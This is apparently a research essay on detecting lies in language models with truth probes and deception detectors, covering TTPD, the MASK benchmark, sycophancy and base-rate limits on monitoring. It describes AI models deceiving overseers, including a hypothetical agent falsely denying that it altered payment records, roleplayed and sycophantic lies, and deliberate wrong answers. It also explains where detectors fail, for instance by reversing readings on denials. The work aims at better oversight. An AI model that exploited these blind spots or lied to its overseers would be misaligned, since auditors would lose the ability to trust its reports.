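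A single direction may not meet all the criteria. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, researchers working with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct separated a direction that works across many kinds of truth from directions that work for only one. They shifted the model's activations along each direction and compared the probabilities of a right and a wrong answer to 1,024 factual questions. The specialized directions raised the ratio of right-answer to wrong-answer probability by about 5% on average, while the general direction lowered it by about 7%. These effects are small, and the general direction may have done badly because it mixes factual truth with sycophancy. Still, the model may not rely on the general direction, even though that direction is the most convenient for an overseer.

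### Do models have beliefs at all?

*Are language models rational?* (2024) sets out an argument that no internal state of a language model is a belief. A belief is correct if it is true, whereas a language model's internal states are correct if they help with its task, which is to predict how text continues. For example, a representation of a popular myth is correct if it helps the model predict what people write, even though the myth is false. On this view, a model can represent the world and still have no beliefs.

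Herrmann and Levinstein reply to a simpler version of this argument, which holds that a model can't really know anything because it only predicts sequences. They object that what a system was trained to do doesn't determine how it does it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, and as a by-product we track the truth about at least some things. A model might likewise track truth because doing so helps it predict text. *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, an online summary of Levinstein and Herrmann's earlier paper, mocks the sceptics with a Scott Alexander story in which an angel denies that human chemists have understood anything, on the grounds that they only abstract "in a mechanical way".

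This reply works better against the simpler argument than against the one about correctness, because a state can track truth without truth being the standard by which it counts as correct. But an overseer doesn't have to settle that question, since a state that tracks truth and guides what the model says can support a lie detector whether or not philosophers would call it a belief. The argument about correctness is also weaker for models that developers have trained further to answer questions correctly, because predicting text is no longer their only task.

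A more practical worry is whose beliefs a probe picks up. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) describes a small network trained on 10,000 short artificial documents by imaginary authors with different beliefs. Each document was internally consistent, but the documents contradicted one another, and so did texts sampled from the network. Yet halfway through a document, a linear classifier could identify which kind of author the network was imitating from its activations, with 98% accuracy.

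A model can be coherent within one text even if it is incoherent overall. A test for oversight should therefore compare readings from the same conversation. Readings from different prompts may conflict simply because the model was imitating different speakers.

### How a reversed reading misjudges a denial

*How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) defines a language model's lie as a false statement it outputs despite demonstrably "knowing" the truth. A detector therefore needs a reading of what the model takes to be true and evidence that the model stated the opposite. The simplest method is to run the probe on the model's statement and flag the statement as a lie if the reading is low.

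Suppose an AI agent manages a company's payment records. An auditor asks whether it altered them, and it replies, "I did not alter the records." The auditor's probe learned only from affirmative statements, and its readings reverse under negation because the polarity-sensitive direction is twice as long as the general one. With the readings from the earlier numerical example, the result is:

| What the agent did | Reading for "I altered the records" | Reading for "I did not alter the records" | Verdict on the denial | Sum of readings |
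|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left the records alone | 0.01 | 0.05 | Lie | 0.06 |
| Altered the records | 0.99 | 0.95 | Honest | 1.94 |

The detector flags the honest denial as a lie and labels the false denial honest. This is a serious failure, because a model hiding something it did will often deny it.

The sums in the last column are far from 1, so the auditor could tell the verdict was unreliable without knowing what happened to the records. In this example, reading only the affirmative sentence and comparing the result with the agent's reply would also give the right verdict. But someone would have to rewrite every claim in the affirmative, which is harder for a claim like "No payments went out without approval".

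Bürger and colleagues designed their TTPD classifier to avoid this reversal, and tested it on 52 scenarios from *How to Catch an AI Liar*. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote the replies, and Bürger sorted them by hand into lies and honest answers. TTPD classified 93.8% of the replies correctly, with a stated margin of 1.5 percentage points. In an earlier version of the comparison, TTPD scored 95%, logistic regression 79% and Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) 73%. TTPD was also much steadier than logistic regression and CCS, which had margins of 8 and 12 points.

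With one reply per scenario, 94% means about three mistakes. Chance variation in such a small sample is around 6 or 7 points either way, so the stated margin understates the uncertainty about performance on new scenarios. TTPD's lead over logistic regression is encouragingly large and fits the idea that handling negation properly improves lie detection. However, TTPD differs from the other methods in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from greater coherence.

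### Is the model asserting anything?

A reading of "false" on a model's statement shows a lie only if the model is presenting the statement as true. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers can't yet test deception detectors properly, because they lack examples that are clearly deceptive or clearly honest. They focus mainly on strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief to bring about some outcome.

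Behavior can mislead without being strategic. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed to relieve itself, simply because whining has led to playing in the garden before. A poker player's bluff is strategic because it depends on what the player expects an opponent to believe. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably more like the dog. To find out, researchers would have to vary what Alice appears to believe and see whether the model adapts.

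Many tests of deception ask a model to play a role. In one scenario from MASK, an honesty benchmark, the model is a secret service agent who knows of a security incident, and the President asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro said they were, but wrote its answer like a scene from a novel, describing its rigid posture and steady voice. MASK would count this as dishonest, although the model may have thought it was writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who had probably written prompts like this, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

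Prompts can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and found it very hard to make the model drop the claim. By contrast, when they told it to stop roleplaying after a MASK prompt, it almost always identified itself as Gemini again. They think the Qwen prompt really changed the model's belief about its identity, which would make "I am Qwen" an honest mistake.

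Coherent readings wouldn't resolve these cases. A probe that scores "I am Qwen" as true and "Google made me" as false gives coherent readings, but it may be tracking a character's beliefs instead of the model's.

Some apparent lies are not attempts to mislead. A dataset by Kretschmar and colleagues originally included a virology question with a warning that the right answer would help the user build a biological weapon. The prompt demanded a single-letter reply. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter, followed by an explanation that the error was a deliberate attempt to disrupt the user's plan. Smith and colleagues suggest that the wrong letter was a compromise between refusing and following the format instruction.

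One response is to look for any statement the model makes but takes to be false, whatever the motive. This is the task truth probes suit best, and examples of such statements are easier to produce. This approach would catch strategic lies, but also many harmless statements. Researchers would still have to decide whether fiction counts and whether a prompt has changed the model's view.

Coherence can help establish what a model believes. Smith and colleagues say that questioning a model is often enough to find out what it believes in a given context, provided its answers agree across rephrasings. This fails if the model is keeping up a lie, because its further answers may be lies too. Checking whether internal readings agree across rephrasings doesn't depend on the model answering honestly.

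### Lies that truth probes miss

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* provides the broadest test of whether a direction learned from ordinary truths also detects lies. Its main experiments use Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and five kinds of truth:

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides |
| Empirical | Water boils at 100°C at sea level |
| Logical | If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C |
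| Fictional | Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor |
| Ethical | I told the jury the correct information |

Linear probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others, and also worked on some earlier tests of deception, such as one in which a model hides insider trading. They failed on two new datasets, with an AUROC of about 0.55.

One of these datasets covers sycophancy. The researchers asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked them again after a user claimed relevant expertise and named an answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted its reply as a lie. They compared each such reply with one in which the model kept its original answer to the same question from the same user.

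In the other dataset, the model is told to pretend to be a dishonest person, and true statements are labeled as lies because the user expects false ones. With these labels, a probe that tracked literal truth would have an AUROC close to 0, and one that tracked what the user expected would be close to 1. The result of 0.55 suggests that the probes tracked neither. It is odd to call a true statement a lie because someone asked for a falsehood, so this failure matters less for oversight than the one on sycophancy.

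The sycophancy result has two possible explanations. The model may have known its new answer was wrong, in which case the probes missed a lie, or the supposed expert may have convinced it, so that there was no lie to detect. The researchers favour the first explanation because they found that fine-tuning moved sycophancy further from other kinds of truth. Probes trained on four of the five kinds had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophancy in the base versions of the 70B and 8B Llama models, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the fine-tuned versions. However, fine-tuning might also have made the models easier to convince.

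Researchers can use entailment to tell these explanations apart. Suppose a user with a doctorate in mathematics says that 91 is prime, and the model agrees. If the model's belief has changed, the probe should also score "91 is divisible by 7" as false. If the probe scores both "91 is prime" and "91 is divisible by 7" as true, the model has probably adopted the user's answer without revising its earlier belief. It may also have failed to connect the two claims, so researchers should first check that it connects them when no user has stated an opinion.

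The probe trained on all the datasets also did well on sycophancy, but its training data included examples of every kind of lie in the test. The paper warns that "coverage is never guaranteed", and an overseer may face a kind of lie that nobody has collected examples of yet.

The angle between two probes' directions is a poor guide to whether one will work on the other's data. The paper proposes a better measure:

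cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_Aᵀ·Σ·w_B / √[(w_Aᵀ·Σ·w_A)(w_Bᵀ·Σ·w_B)].

Here w_A and w_B are the probes' weights, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations on the test data, so directions in which the activations barely vary count for little. Suppose w_A is (1, 3), w_B is (1, −3), and the activations vary independently, with a variance of 100 along the first axis and 1 along the second. The ordinary cosine is −0.8, which makes the probes seem nearly opposite. The new measure is 0.83, because both probes' scores depend mostly on the first axis.

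This measure explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The high figure is less surprising given that the measure is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If the probe trained on that kind of data is nearly perfect, another probe with closely matching scores will also do well. The measure also requires labelled examples of the new kind of lie, so it can't predict whether a detector will work on a kind of lie that nobody has seen.

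### Detecting deception without reading beliefs

A lie detector can work without reading beliefs. The one in *How to Catch an AI Liar* doesn't use activations or require the right answer. It is a logistic regression on the model's answers to a fixed set of unrelated yes-or-no questions, asked after a suspected lie. It was trained on GPT-3.5 prompted to lie about facts, but it also worked on other models, on models fine-tuned to lie, on sycophantic lies and on lies told in situations such as sales. Truth probes did badly on sycophancy, although the datasets were different.

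Researchers have also trained probes directly on activations from honest and deceptive text. Such a probe only needs to detect some sign that reliably accompanies deception, so it doesn't have to give a statement and its negation opposite readings. Smith and colleagues compare this with interrogation, which works to the extent that people are more stressed when they lie.

Lies may have no common internal sign. A chess program can often attack by moving one piece out of another's way without representing this tactic internally, since each move may come from a separate search. Deception could likewise be a pattern in a model's behavior without a common internal cause. People can also lie without stress, and a more capable model might similarly lie without the signs that accompany current models' lies.

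Researchers can't easily tell whether a lie detector that works on roleplay also works on strategic deception, because they lack clear examples of strategic deception to test it on. They could take labels from the model's written reasoning, but that would leave out any deception the model doesn't write down. They could also train a false belief into a model and then have it lie about that belief. But they would first have to confirm that the model had adopted the belief, which requires the same ability to measure beliefs that they are trying to establish.

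Coherence tests avoid part of this difficulty because they need neither examples of deception nor known answers. This makes them one of the few checks available when a model contains information its overseers lack. But they only test the reading of each statement, so they can't show whether a false statement was a lie, a mistake or a line in a story.

A detector trained on deception and a truth probe would work well together. The detector can flag a reply as possibly deceptive, and the probe can help identify which claim in it the model represents as false. Their errors probably have different causes, so agreement between them would be better evidence than either result alone.

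### How many violations can each use tolerate?

The rarer lies are, the more accurate a detector has to be. Let π be the share of replies that are lies, and let e be the detector's error rate, assumed to be the same for lies and honest replies. The share of flagged replies that are really lies is

π(1 − e) / [π(1 − e) + (1 − π)e].

If a lie detector has the same error rate on lies and honest replies, exactly half of its flags are false alarms when that rate equals the share of replies that are lies. If one reply in 100 is a lie, an error rate above 1% means that most flags are false alarms.

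We can turn this into a limit on violations, because a probe's average error rate is at least half its hard violation rate. If the violation rate is above 2π, the error rate must be above π, and most flags will be false alarms. The table compares these limits with what a detector that is 94% accurate, as TTPD was, would achieve:

| How common lies are | Flags that are really lies, at 94% accuracy | Violation rate above which most flags are false alarms |
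|---|---|---|
| 1 reply in 10 | 64% | 20% |
| 1 reply in 100 | 14% | 2% |
| 1 reply in 1,000 | 1.5% | 0.2% |

These limits are based on the assumption that the detector errs as often on real replies as on the test statements. An overseer could reduce false alarms by flagging only the lowest readings, but would then miss more lies. A violation rate below the limit doesn't show that a detector is good enough.

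Triage, or deciding which answers deserve a closer look, is the least demanding use. Bao and colleagues give the example of selective question answering, in which a system withholds answers that a probe scores as doubtful. An error results in a withheld answer or an unnecessary check, so even a violation rate of 20% might be acceptable if the violations are spread evenly, but not if they are concentrated in denials. A probe whose scores reverse on sentences containing "not" would rank lying denials last for review, which is worse than choosing answers at random.

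A monitor can save reviewers a lot of work, even though lies may be rare in deployment. Among 10,000 replies with 10 lies, a detector that is 94% accurate would flag about 609 replies, including nine of the lies, so reviewers would need to read only 6% of the replies to find most of the lies. This works only if they can establish the truth some other way, such as from a log of what the agent did. Smith and colleagues point out that costly steps, such as pausing a model's deployment, need evidence that the detector works.

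If nobody can check a flagged reply, the reading is the only evidence for acting on it. If one reply in 1,000 is a lie, even a detector whose flags are right half the time would need a violation rate of at most 0.2%, or about three violations in 1,600 pairs. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes on LLaMA 30b probably broke the negation rule in at least 45% of pairs. More recent probes do far better, but none of the studies discussed here shows a rate as low as 0.2% across negation, quantifiers and entailment. The overseer would also need evidence that the model uses the representation and isn't playing a character.

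The evidence also comes from fairly small or old models. Researchers have tested truth probes on lies only in open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, all released by the end of 2024. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens found that such probes can miss a falsehood early in a long conversation. Smith and colleagues studied Gemini 2.5 and Gemma 3, but their case studies rely on the models' replies, not on probes. More capable models may give more coherent readings, but they may also be better at staying in character, which a coherence test can't detect.
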